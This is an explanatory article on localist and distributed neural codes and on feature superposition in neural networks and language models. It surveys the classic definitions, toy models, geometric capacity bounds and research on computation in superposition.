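# Localist and Distributed Encoding of Concepts and Relations in Neural Embedding Spaces

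## What localist and distributed codes are

A neural code is the scheme that links the activity of a neural network's units to the information about the world that the network holds. In a localist code, each concept has its own unit, so an observer who knows which unit belongs to which concept can read the network's state one unit at a time. In a distributed code, each concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many concepts. Both terms come from neuroscience and from connectionism, the branch of cognitive science that models thought with networks of simple, neuron-like elements. Researchers now also use them when studying language models, where they have to decide whether to examine single units or combinations of them.

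The most extreme version of localist coding is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to one's grandmother and to nobody else. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the idea started as a joke, and a scheme with a separate neuron for every feature would probably generalise badly to new but related inputs. Psychologists who defend localist models usually defend a weaker version, in which a unit responds to the grandmother more than to anyone else.

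### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

Each layer of a network has a fixed number of units, or neurons, and each neuron takes on a number, its activation, for each input. The activations of a layer with $d$ neurons form the activation vector $h = (h_1, \dots, h_d)$, which one can picture as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. An embedding is an activation vector that represents a particular item, such as a word or an image.

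Every neuron is an axis of that space. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) writes neuron $i$ as the vector $e_i$, which has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. A direction is any vector of length 1. Each $e_i$ is a direction, and so is $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which points halfway between the first two neurons. Most directions mix many neurons.

The dot product measures how far an activation vector extends along a direction $w$:

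$$h \cdot w = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_d w_d$$

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a direction for "furriness". If the activation vector at a layer extends far along that direction, the model represents the input as very furry at that layer. When $w$ is the axis of neuron 3, the dot product $h \cdot w$ is $h_3$. A linear readout fires when $h \cdot w$ exceeds a threshold $t$. Neurons typically begin by computing the same kind of weighted sum of the previous layer, so the next layer can access in a single step whatever a linear readout can select.

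Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for opposite ones. A space of $d$ dimensions contains at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions.

A change of basis describes the same vectors using different axes. If the new axes are a rotation of the old ones, the coordinates change, but all lengths, dot products and cosines stay the same. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns (1, 0), in which one neuron is active, into (0.71, 0.71), in which both neurons are active.

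Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to this vector. Attention blocks move information between token positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), also called feed-forward networks, process each position separately. An MLP multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines a neuron as one of the MLP's intermediate dimensions.

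The nonlinearity in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from all other axes in that space. Researchers therefore say that the layer has a privileged basis. Nothing comparable distinguishes the axes of the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and leave the model's output unchanged, apart from some complications in the normalisation steps. There is thus little reason to expect training to align a given coordinate of the stream, such as coordinate 512, with any concept.

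A concept is something that an item can be or have, such as being a dog, being red or being plural. A relation holds between two items: Paris is the capital of France, and "queen" is the female counterpart of "king". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use the word "feature" for both. They trace the popularity of the idea that networks represent features as directions partly to a regularity in word embeddings:

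$$\text{emb}(\text{queen}) \approx \text{emb}(\text{king}) + v_{\text{male} \to \text{female}}$$

Here a single vector $v$ represents a relation, and adding it to one item leads to that item's counterpart. Terms such as "gender" are ambiguous here because they can mean an attribute of one word or the change from one word to another. Bau describes one influential line of work that defines the concept as the change.

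### Rival definitions

The standard definitions come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps to represent many entities. Ten units that all switch on for dogs and for nothing else meet the first condition but not the second, so they form a localist code with redundant units.

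Hinton and colleagues also describe the distributed scheme in terms of sets. Each unit stands for a set of items, and the active units together identify the item that belongs to all their sets. They argue that assigning a unit to a set is better than assigning it to a single item, provided that membership in the set implies something about membership in other sets.

Their main argument for such codes is that they generalise automatically. A network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. In a localist network, the change affects only the chimpanzee unit's connections, so the designer has to add another mechanism for generalisation, such as activation that spreads from a unit to its neighbours.

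Damage also affects localist and distributed codes differently. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with 30 letter units, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for elements of meaning. It learned to link 20 letter strings to arbitrary meanings with 99.9% accuracy. Removing any one intermediate unit typically raised errors slightly on several words, whereas a network with one unit per word would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word. In another test, noise on the connections cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. Retraining on most of the words then also improved performance on the omitted ones, even though the words and meanings were paired at random. Hinton and colleagues regard this recovery as a signature of distributed representation.

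Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, argued that a model with localist representations is localist even if it also contains distributed ones. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, restates the criterion. A model is localist with respect to a class of entities, such as faces, if for every familiar face at least one node responds maximally to that face, and the maximal response serves to indicate it. Several nodes may respond maximally to the same face, and a node may respond partially to other faces. For example, a node for Page's great-aunt may respond quite strongly to a picture of his grandmother, who looked like her, as long as it responds most strongly to the great-aunt. Finding a unit that responds to many things therefore does not rule out a localist model. Page also treats the criterion as all or nothing, so he rejects the term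 "semi-distributed".

Whether a code is localist depends on what it is supposed to encode. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, uses the example of the interactive activation model, a 1981 model of reading with separate units for parts of letters, letters and words. Its letter units are localist for letters. They also meet both conditions of a distributed code for words, because several letter units represent each word and each letter unit helps represent many words. Course slides from the University of Toronto define "distributed" as a many-to-many relation between two types of representation, such as concepts and neurons. The slides compare "distributed" to "moving", which also needs a frame of reference.

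Roy concludes that the only real difference between localist and distributed codes is whether a unit has a meaning regardless of the state of the other units. This test is loose, because almost any unit's activity carries some information by itself, even if it only rules out half of the possibilities. Units differ in whether the items that activate them have a description shorter than a list of those items.

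The philosopher Tim van Gelder found that connectionists used "distributed" in several senses, and LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reviews the 1991 version of his analysis. Some researchers call a representation distributed when it is extended, meaning that it uses many units for each item. Others mean a coarse code, in which each unit responds to a broad range of inputs and the ranges overlap. Hinton and colleagues show that coarse tuning can make a code more precise for features with $k$ continuous parameters. If $n$ units each respond within a radius $r$, the accuracy grows as $n r^{k-1}$, so doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy for a six-parameter feature by 32, as long as few features are present at once.

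Van Gelder preferred a stronger sense of distribution, superposition, in which the same resources represent several contents. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), had already called superposition the essence of distribution, but a later encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, allows that the essence might be some other property.

The word "superposition" has since acquired a narrower meaning in current work on trained networks, where it refers to storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that cannot all be orthogonal. A code can be superposed in van Gelder's sense without being superposed in this one. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, considered the confusion serious enough to call the two traditional terms a poor description of neural codes.

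### Sixteen coloured shapes

The differences between the codes can be counted in an example that Simon Thorpe devised in 1989 and Olah (2023) takes up in *Distributed Representations*. Each object has one of four colours (red, green, blue, black) and one of four shapes (circle, square, triangle, star), so there are sixteen possible objects. Every unit is either on or off. The pair code has one unit for each combination of colour and shape. The attribute code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape. The dense code assigns each object a different one of the sixteen on-off patterns of four units.

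| Code | Units | Units on per object | Sets of objects it can hold unambiguously | Selections open to a linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair code (Thorpe: "local") | 16 | 1 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Attribute code ("semi-local") | 8 | 2 | 105 | 6,902 |
| Dense code ("high-distributed") | 4 | 0 to 4 | 16 | 1,882 |

A selection is a choice of which objects should make the readout fire when shown one at a time. With 16 objects, there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ selections and the same number of sets of objects, counting the empty set.

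In the pair code, each active unit stands for one object that is present, so the code can represent any set of objects. A readout can also select any combination of them. To fire for black circles and blue triangles, but for neither black triangles nor blue circles, it gives a weight of 1 to two units and 0 to the rest. To select a whole colour, such as red, it adds up the four units for red objects. Olah cautions that a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, would therefore detect "red" in this code without error, even though the code has no feature for red, only four unrelated units whose objects happen to be red.

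In the attribute code, a red circle turns on the unit for red and the unit for circle. This represents a single object unambiguously, but a red circle and a blue square together turn on the same four units as a red square and a blue circle. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. The code is unambiguous only for sets whose members all share a colour or all share a shape, such as a red circle and a red star.

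Single attributes are the easiest thing to read from this code, since each takes a weight on one unit. Weights of 1 on red and circle, with a threshold of 1.5, pick out the red circle alone. No weights, however, can select the red circle and the blue square while rejecting the red square and the blue circle. Write $a$ for the weights on colours and $b$ for those on shapes. The two acceptances require

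$$a_{\text{red}} + b_{\text{circle}} > t \quad \text{and} \quad a_{\text{blue}} + b_{\text{square}} > t,$$

so the four weights together exceed $2t$. The two rejections require

$$a_{\text{red}} + b_{\text{square}} \le t \quad \text{and} \quad a_{\text{blue}} + b_{\text{circle}} \le t,$$

so the same four weights add up to at most $2t$, which is a contradiction. Hinton and colleagues give a version with letters. In a toy vocabulary where "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not, no weighting of individual letters separates words from non-words. Units for the letter pairs "wi" and "le" solve the problem, and the network does not need a separate unit for every word.

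The dense code uses every pattern to represent a single object, so it has none left to represent two objects at once or no object. Attributes such as color are also hard to read from it. If patterns are assigned to objects arbitrarily, the four red objects can have any of 1,820 sets of patterns, and a linear readout can separate them from the other twelve objects for only 88 of those sets, about 5%. Each unit is on for exactly eight objects, which generally have nothing else in common.

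The definitions disagree about the attribute code. It is clearly localist for colours and shapes. For whole objects, it is distributed by the 1986 definition and fails Page's criterion for a localist code, because the red unit responds just as strongly to a red square as to a red circle and so does not indicate either one. The code involves superposition in van Gelder's sense, since the red unit helps represent four objects, but not in the current narrower sense, since the eight attributes have eight orthogonal axes.

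### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that the eight-unit attribute code and the four-unit dense code use different strategies, so ranking the codes by size as more or less distributed confuses the two. The attribute code uses colours and shapes as its features instead of coloured shapes, and the network represents an object by combining them, which is composition. The dense code uses coloured shapes as its features, like the sixteen-unit code, but packs all sixteen into four units, which is superposition.

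With composition, a readout trained to detect green in squares and circles also detects it in a green star, even if its training included no stars. In the attribute code, two different objects of the same colour have a cosine of 1/2, which reflects the colour they share, while in the pair code any two different objects have a cosine of 0. Superposition fits many unrelated items into few units, but items with similar patterns need not have anything in common, so what a readout learns about one item does not generalise to others.

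The strategies also compete, because a state used for a combination of features is unavailable for an extra feature. A group of $m$ binary units has $2^m$ states. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, the code needs a separate state for each of the $2^n$ combinations, so $n$ cannot exceed $m$. If no two features ever occur together, each needs only one state, and $m$ units can represent up to $2^m$ features, though reading them back then takes a nonlinear step. If Olah is right, a network trades generalisation against room for extra features, although writers on distributed representations have often credited them with both at once.

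The count assumes binary units. With continuous activations, it requires an assumption about precision, because, as Hinton and colleagues remark, a single number of unlimited precision could hold infinite information. Olah presents the argument as an informal note and does not claim to be the first to make it.

In practice the competition is milder than the count suggests, because features rarely combine freely. Every object in the example has exactly one colour and one shape, so only 16 of the 256 states of the eight attribute units occur, and a tighter code can represent them with fewer units. Thorpe's remaining code, the "semi-distributed" one, does so by having units A and B together mean green, and units D and E together mean square. The colours overlap with one another and so do the shapes, but the two groups use separate units. A readout that adds A and B still detects green, although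 any other colour that uses A or B adds some false signal. A code can tolerate more overlap when its features are less often active together, and compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, makes this relationship precise.

### The rotated localist code

Some codes look distributed for a duller reason. Take two features with values $f_1$ and $f_2$, and suppose that each has its own neuron, so that $h = (f_1, f_2)$. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that the features lie along the directions $w_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $w_2 = (-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations become

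$$h_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both neurons now respond to both features. But $h \cdot w_1$ is exactly $f_1$, because the two directions are orthogonal. Rotating back restores the original code.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this case to distinguish superposition from polysemanticity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to several unrelated properties. Superposition can make neurons polysemantic, but so can rotation alone, and polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a network has run out of dimensions.

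Olah treats the rotated code as trivial because rotation does not change the geometry. But rotation matters to someone who catalogues neurons one at a time, because each neuron would represent a mixture of concepts. The residual stream has no privileged axes, so one should expect such mixtures there even from a code that gives every concept its own dimension.

### Three questions about neurons, directions and relations

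People debating localist and distributed codes tend to conflate three questions: whether a concept has its own neuron, whether it has its own direction, and whether a relation has its own direction or is a combination of directions shared with other relations.

Older studies mostly examine whether a code is localist at the level of individual neurons. Rotating the space changes the answer, so the question is clearly useful only where the architecture gives the neuron axes a special role, as in an MLP layer. A code that is not localist in its neurons may still be localist in other directions, as the rotated code shows.

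A linear readout can find a concept that has no separate direction in the code. It can pick the red circle out of the attribute code along the sum of the red axis and the circle axis, both of which serve other objects. It can also find red in the pair code, even though red is not a feature there. A failed readout does not show that a concept lacks a direction, either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, where activations are a linear function of the features, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover the features, and shows that the first does not guarantee the second. Some concepts may not be represented as directions at all. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and they stress that any such claim holds for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature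 and set of test data.

The question about relations needs a separate answer from the one about concepts, as the coloured shapes show. One relation takes a red object to the green object of the same shape. In the pair code, the step from red circle to green circle is $e_{\text{green circle}} - e_{\text{red circle}}$. Each of the four shapes uses a different pair of units for this step, so the four steps are mutually orthogonal and the relation has no common direction, even though every object has its own neuron. In the attribute code, all four steps are the same vector, $e_{\text{green}} - e_{\text{red}}$, so the relation has a single direction that combines two attribute axes. The step from red to blue also uses the red axis, which gives the two relations a cosine of 1/2.

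Similarly, the offset from "king" to "queen" could be a direction dedicated to that relation, or it could result from a gender attribute that also separates "uncle" from "aunt". The difference between a country and a city does not fully explain the capital-of relation, because it is the same for France and Paris as for Japan and Tokyo. Adding a shared offset to the vector for France gives Paris, rather than another capital, only if the vector for Paris already contains something particular to France.

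## Superposition: storing more features than there are dimensions

A network that stores more than $d$ features in $d$ dimensions must let some of their directions overlap. This can work because a high-dimensional space contains a huge number of almost orthogonal directions and a typical input activates only a few features. The best-known treatment is *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). The idea is older, but they knew of no earlier clear demonstration in a neural network.

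### Nearly orthogonal directions

Take a fixed unit vector $w$ and a random unit vector $v$ in $d$ dimensions. If the first axis points along $w$, the dot product $v \cdot w$ is the first coordinate of $v$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $v$ add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square has a mean of $1/d$. Both vectors have length 1, so the dot product is also their cosine, and its typical size is

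$$|\cos(v, w)| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

This is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.032 in 1,000 dimensions, where two random directions typically come within two degrees of a right angle.

Large cosines are rare. The probability that a random pair has a cosine beyond $\pm\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $n$ vectors form fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, the expected number of pairs that exceed the limit is below $n^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. As long as this number is below 1, some set of $n$ directions has no such pair, so a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at least

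$$n = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

nearly orthogonal directions. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that is about 22,000. Doubling $d$ squares the number, to about 485 million. The tolerance matters as much as the dimension, however. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula guarantees only 12 directions in 1,000 dimensions, which is worse than the 1,000 orthogonal ones that certainly exist.

The overlaps cannot all be arbitrarily small. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses the Welch–Rankin bound, by which the largest absolute cosine among $n$ unit vectors is at least

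$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}.$$

When $n$ is much larger than $d$, this is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 100,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, it is 0.031. Random directions overlap by about that much on average, although the largest cosine among their five billion pairs will be around 0.2.

### Noise from other active features

Suppose that feature $i$ has the value $f_i$ and the unit direction $w_i$, and that the activation vector is the sum $h = \sum_j f_j w_j$. Reading along $w_i$ gives

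$$h \cdot w_i = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \,(w_j \cdot w_i).$$

The sum on the right is the interference. If the directions are random and $k$ other features are active with a value of 1, the sum has $k$ terms with random signs and a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Their variances add up to $k/d$, so the noise on the readout is about

$$\sqrt{k/d}.$$

With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 20$, the noise is 0.14, against a signal of 1. A threshold of 0.5 is then 3.5 standard deviations above zero, and an inactive feature has a probability of about 0.0002 of crossing it. If the layer stores 100,000 features, about 20 inactive ones cross the threshold on every input, as many as are active. A threshold of 0.65 works much better, producing a false alarm about once in five inputs and missing an active feature about once in nine. With 100 active features, the noise rises to 0.32, and a threshold of 0.5 produces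 more than 5,000 false alarms per input.

The number of active features, $k$, therefore limits the code much more than the number of stored features, $n$. To keep false alarms rare among the $n$ features, the threshold must exceed the noise by a factor of about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which allows $k$ to grow roughly in proportion to $d/\log n$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves a result of this form for ReLU readouts when the active features are selected at random. In an unlucky selection, the overlaps can all have the same sign. The interference then grows as $k/\sqrt{d}$, so guarantees that cover every selection hold only up to about $\sqrt{d}$ active features.

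### The toy model

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so Elhage and colleagues made up their own. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. A value is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $n$ columns compresses the input to $d$ numbers, $h = Wx$. Column $W_i$ gives the direction of feature $i$, and its length shows how strongly the network stores that feature. The transpose of the same matrix then reads the features back, with a bias $b$ and a ReLU:

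$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2.$$

One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network gave the five most important features orthogonal directions and did not store the rest, regardless of sparsity. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As sparsity increased, it began to store additional features, starting with the less important ones in antipodal pairs (two features with opposite directions). At high sparsity, all the features overlapped.

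Storing two features in one dimension shows why the ReLU matters. With $W = [1, -1]$, the network stores $h = x_1 - x_2$ and reads back $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both readouts are exact, because the ReLU replaces the negative number with 0. If both are active, each readout is wrong by the smaller of the two values. When each feature is active with probability $p$, the expected squared error is $p^2/3$. Storing the first feature exactly and always guessing the average value of the second gives an expected squared error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Superposition has the lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7, and at $p = 0.05$ its error is 19 times smaller.

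Sparsity does not improve a purely linear readout here. Shi and colleagues note that such a readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a ReLU readout leaves a share that approaches zero as the features become sparser. They therefore define superposition relative to a class of decoders. The feature directions must overlap, and a decoder from that class must recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

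### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time. The five feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. The table shows the readouts before the bias and the ReLU, assuming each direction has length 1. The features are labelled A to E in order around the pentagon.

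| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only A is active, the ReLU removes the negative false signals at C and D. A negative bias can remove the positive ones at B and E, and slightly longer direction vectors offset the bias's effect on A. Activating A and B together also produces little error. But when A and C are both active, B has the strongest readout even though it is inactive. If each feature is active 5% of the time, about a tenth of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, so the benefit of storing three extra features outweighs this error.

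To measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension of its own scores 1. In an antipodal pair each feature scores 1/2, and in the pentagon 2/5. In models with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at such fractions, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this tidy geometry was at least partly a quirk of the toy model. Its features are all independent of one another, which is not true of the contents of real text.

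### Compressed sensing and linear readouts

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates why recovery depends on sparsity with an example in which red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of the three colours cancel, so a dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) maps to the same point as a salmon pink with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3), and no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of the three colours are present at once, salmon cannot occur, and each point corresponds to only one mixture.

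Compressed sensing generalises this. It studies how to recover a list of $n$ numbers, of which at most $k$ are nonzero, from $d$ weighted sums of them. The classical result is that

$$d \approx C\,k \log(n/k)$$

sums are enough for exact recovery, where $C$ is a constant. Turned around, the formula says that for a fixed $k$ the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The recovery method searches all the lists that would produce the observed sums and picks the one with the smallest total of absolute values. A network layer cannot run such a search in one step.

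*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* calculates how many dimensions are needed if features are read linearly instead. Keeping each overlap below $\varepsilon/k$ is enough to keep the total interference from $k$ features below $\varepsilon$ in every case. Putting that tolerance into the formula for nearly orthogonal directions gives a dimension of about $k^2 \log n$, for fixed $\varepsilon$. The paper proves that no linear method can do much better, and that adding a bias and an activation function to each readout does not help much either. For a million features with 20 active, $k \log(n/k)$ is about 216 and $k^2 \log n$ is about 5,500, ignoring constant factors.

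Exponential capacity also depends on $k$ staying fixed. In the toy model, each feature is active with a fixed probability, so adding features also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues calculate that capacity then grows only in proportion to $d$, although more features still fit per dimension when they are sparser.

A feature can be written into a layer along one direction and read out along another. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. The readout vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover both features perfectly, because each is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that strongly correlated directions can also work when features outnumber dimensions. A high cosine between two feature directions therefore does not prove that the features interfere with each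 other's readouts.

### Correlated features and helpful interference

In real text, features tend to occur together, and interference from a related feature can carry useful information. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by training the toy model on word lists from Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in the WikiText-103 corpus, excluding common function words, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave them 1.6 million training examples with realistic correlations and a known set of features.

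The trained networks used the correlations. In one with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" pointed towards the winter months. This overlap strengthened the signal for "Christmas" when it occurred with "December", but when all the months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out. Although none of the months was orthogonal to the others, a linear decoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.98, meaning that it explained 98% of the variance.

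"Beatles" is a more extreme case. The network barely recovered the word when it was the only one in the input. In real passages, its $R^2$ was above 0.5, and in 81% of the passages that contained the word, the network recovered it better than when it stood alone. Much of the evidence for "Beatles" thus came from the surrounding words, so a successful readout does not show that the word has a strong signal of its own. The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false alarms in similar passages that lacked the word.

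Prieto and colleagues also explain when training favours such arrangements. Storing $n$ features along directions of nearly unit length and filtering out the noise requires squared weights that add up to about $n$, while projecting correlated features onto their $d$ main patterns of variation requires a total of only $d$. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours the projection. Clusters of related words appeared in networks with 200 dimensions, faded at 800, and returned at 800 when weight decay was added. Noise filtering was still common. In an 800-dimensional network, 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder, while 522 of the most frequent could be read linearly.

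Circles and maps in a network can also arise without correlated features. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to judge the relative position of two American cities, such as whether one lay north-west of the other. The training data contained no correlations between cities, but the network still arranged them as a map because it had learned their two coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when only the coordinate directions were kept, and to 22% when only those directions were removed. The map reflects two numerical features that the network needed for its task, and requires no superposition.

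### Groups of features and dropped features

Cosines compare features two at a time. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, look for groups instead. In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails lie in opposite directions along a third axis. They compute the frame operator

$$F = WW^\top = \sum_i W_i W_i^\top,$$

which stays the same however one orders the features. An eigenvalue of $F$ tells how much $F$ stretches vectors in a particular subspace, its eigenspace. For unit-length features that fill such a subspace evenly, it equals the number of features per dimension. Here it is 3/2 for the plane and 2 for the axis. Features in different eigenspaces are orthogonal and cannot interfere.

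Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. In nearly all of them, the dimensionalities $D_i$ added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions. They prove that if the sum is exact, every feature lies in a single eigenspace and the features in each eigenspace spread out evenly, which accounts for the triangles, pentagons and other shapes that Elhage and colleagues saw. They have confirmed the condition only in toy models. The eigenvalues also cannot separate every group of features. For example, two antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes do not interact, but they share an eigenspace because both have an eigenvalue of 2.

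The training method also affects which features a network stores. Earlier work had found that adversarial training, which adds small perturbations chosen to cause errors, reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy models with 20 dimensions on 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. This supports the explanation that adversarially trained networks have less superposition because they store fewer features. But the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and the perturbations could be several times larger than any weak feature's value, so it is unsurprising that the weak features were useless under attack. The experiment also does not show whether larger networks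 drop features in the same way.

### Computing on superposed features

Storing features helps only if later layers can use them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) studies a network that receives $n$ on-off features, few of them active, and computes the logical AND of every pair. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, $\text{ReLU}(x_a + x_b - 1)$, which outputs 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

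Their construction shares neurons among pairs:

1. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it turns on when at least two features in its subset are active.
2. To find out whether $a$ and $b$ are both active, a readout averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both.
3. If both are active, all of these neurons are on. If only $a$ is active, a neuron turns on only when its subset happens to include another active feature, which is rare, so the average stays near 0.

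The outputs form a distributed code for the pairs. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer first has to read them along their directions, and the noise from that step means it needs more neurons. The abstract gives the total as about $n^{2/3}$. According to the detailed theorem, a single layer needs only about $\sqrt{n}$, and the abstract's figure is the width for deep networks, where extra layers clean up the noise between steps.

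For a million features, $n^{2/3}$ is 10,000, compared with 500 billion pairs. However, these estimates leave out powers of $\log n$, which can be large. In the proof for inputs that are not superposed, the width grows as $\log^8 n$, which is over a billion for a million features. The results describe how the number of neurons needed grows for very large networks, but are of little use for estimating how many a network of realistic size would need.

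Computing with features still takes many more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, computing $m$ output features takes at least about $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons, although about $\log m$ can be enough to represent them. For a million outputs, that is roughly 3,700 neurons compared with 14, ignoring constant factors. Their bound applies to families of tasks, such as computing any chosen list of ANDs, where the weights have to encode which features to combine. Computing all pairs is a single fixed task and can therefore need fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a layer with $d$ neurons can store and compute with around $d^2$ features, far fewer than the exponential number it could store without computing with them.

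A network may solve such tasks differently from the construction by Hänni and colleagues, which uses sparse connections. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the same all-pairs problem. Hänni and colleagues also prove that ANDs can be read linearly from a wide layer with random weights, even though the layer has not been trained to compute or use them.

Overlap also complicates the study of weights. If two features share part of a direction, a connection meant for one also affects the other. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these accidental connections as a central obstacle to explaining how a network behaves in general, rather than on one example.

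### What the theory predicts about trained networks

The theory predicts superposition where useful features are numerous and rare. Language seems to meet these conditions. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people who probably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. Widespread polysemantic neurons would also be consistent with superposition, but rotating the feature directions away from the neuron axes can produce them without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and adds that feature-extraction methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

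*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) provides a more quantitative test using the output matrix of language models, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The mean squared overlap between rows falls roughly as $1/d$, as the geometry predicts. If overlaps cause most of a model's errors, its loss should also fall as $1/d$, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The measured exponent is 0.91 ± 0.04. The match is encouraging, but random vectors have the same average overlap, and some overlap is unavoidable when the vocabulary has more tokens than the model has dimensions. The overlap measurement also covers only output tokens, so it does not show how many concepts the inner layers represent.

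To count those concepts, one has to decide what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions:

- Any function of the input. This admits arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car".
- Any property that people can understand. This excludes useful properties that nobody has thought of yet.
- Any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues prefer this one, but it is hard to apply to features that researchers have only seen in superposition.

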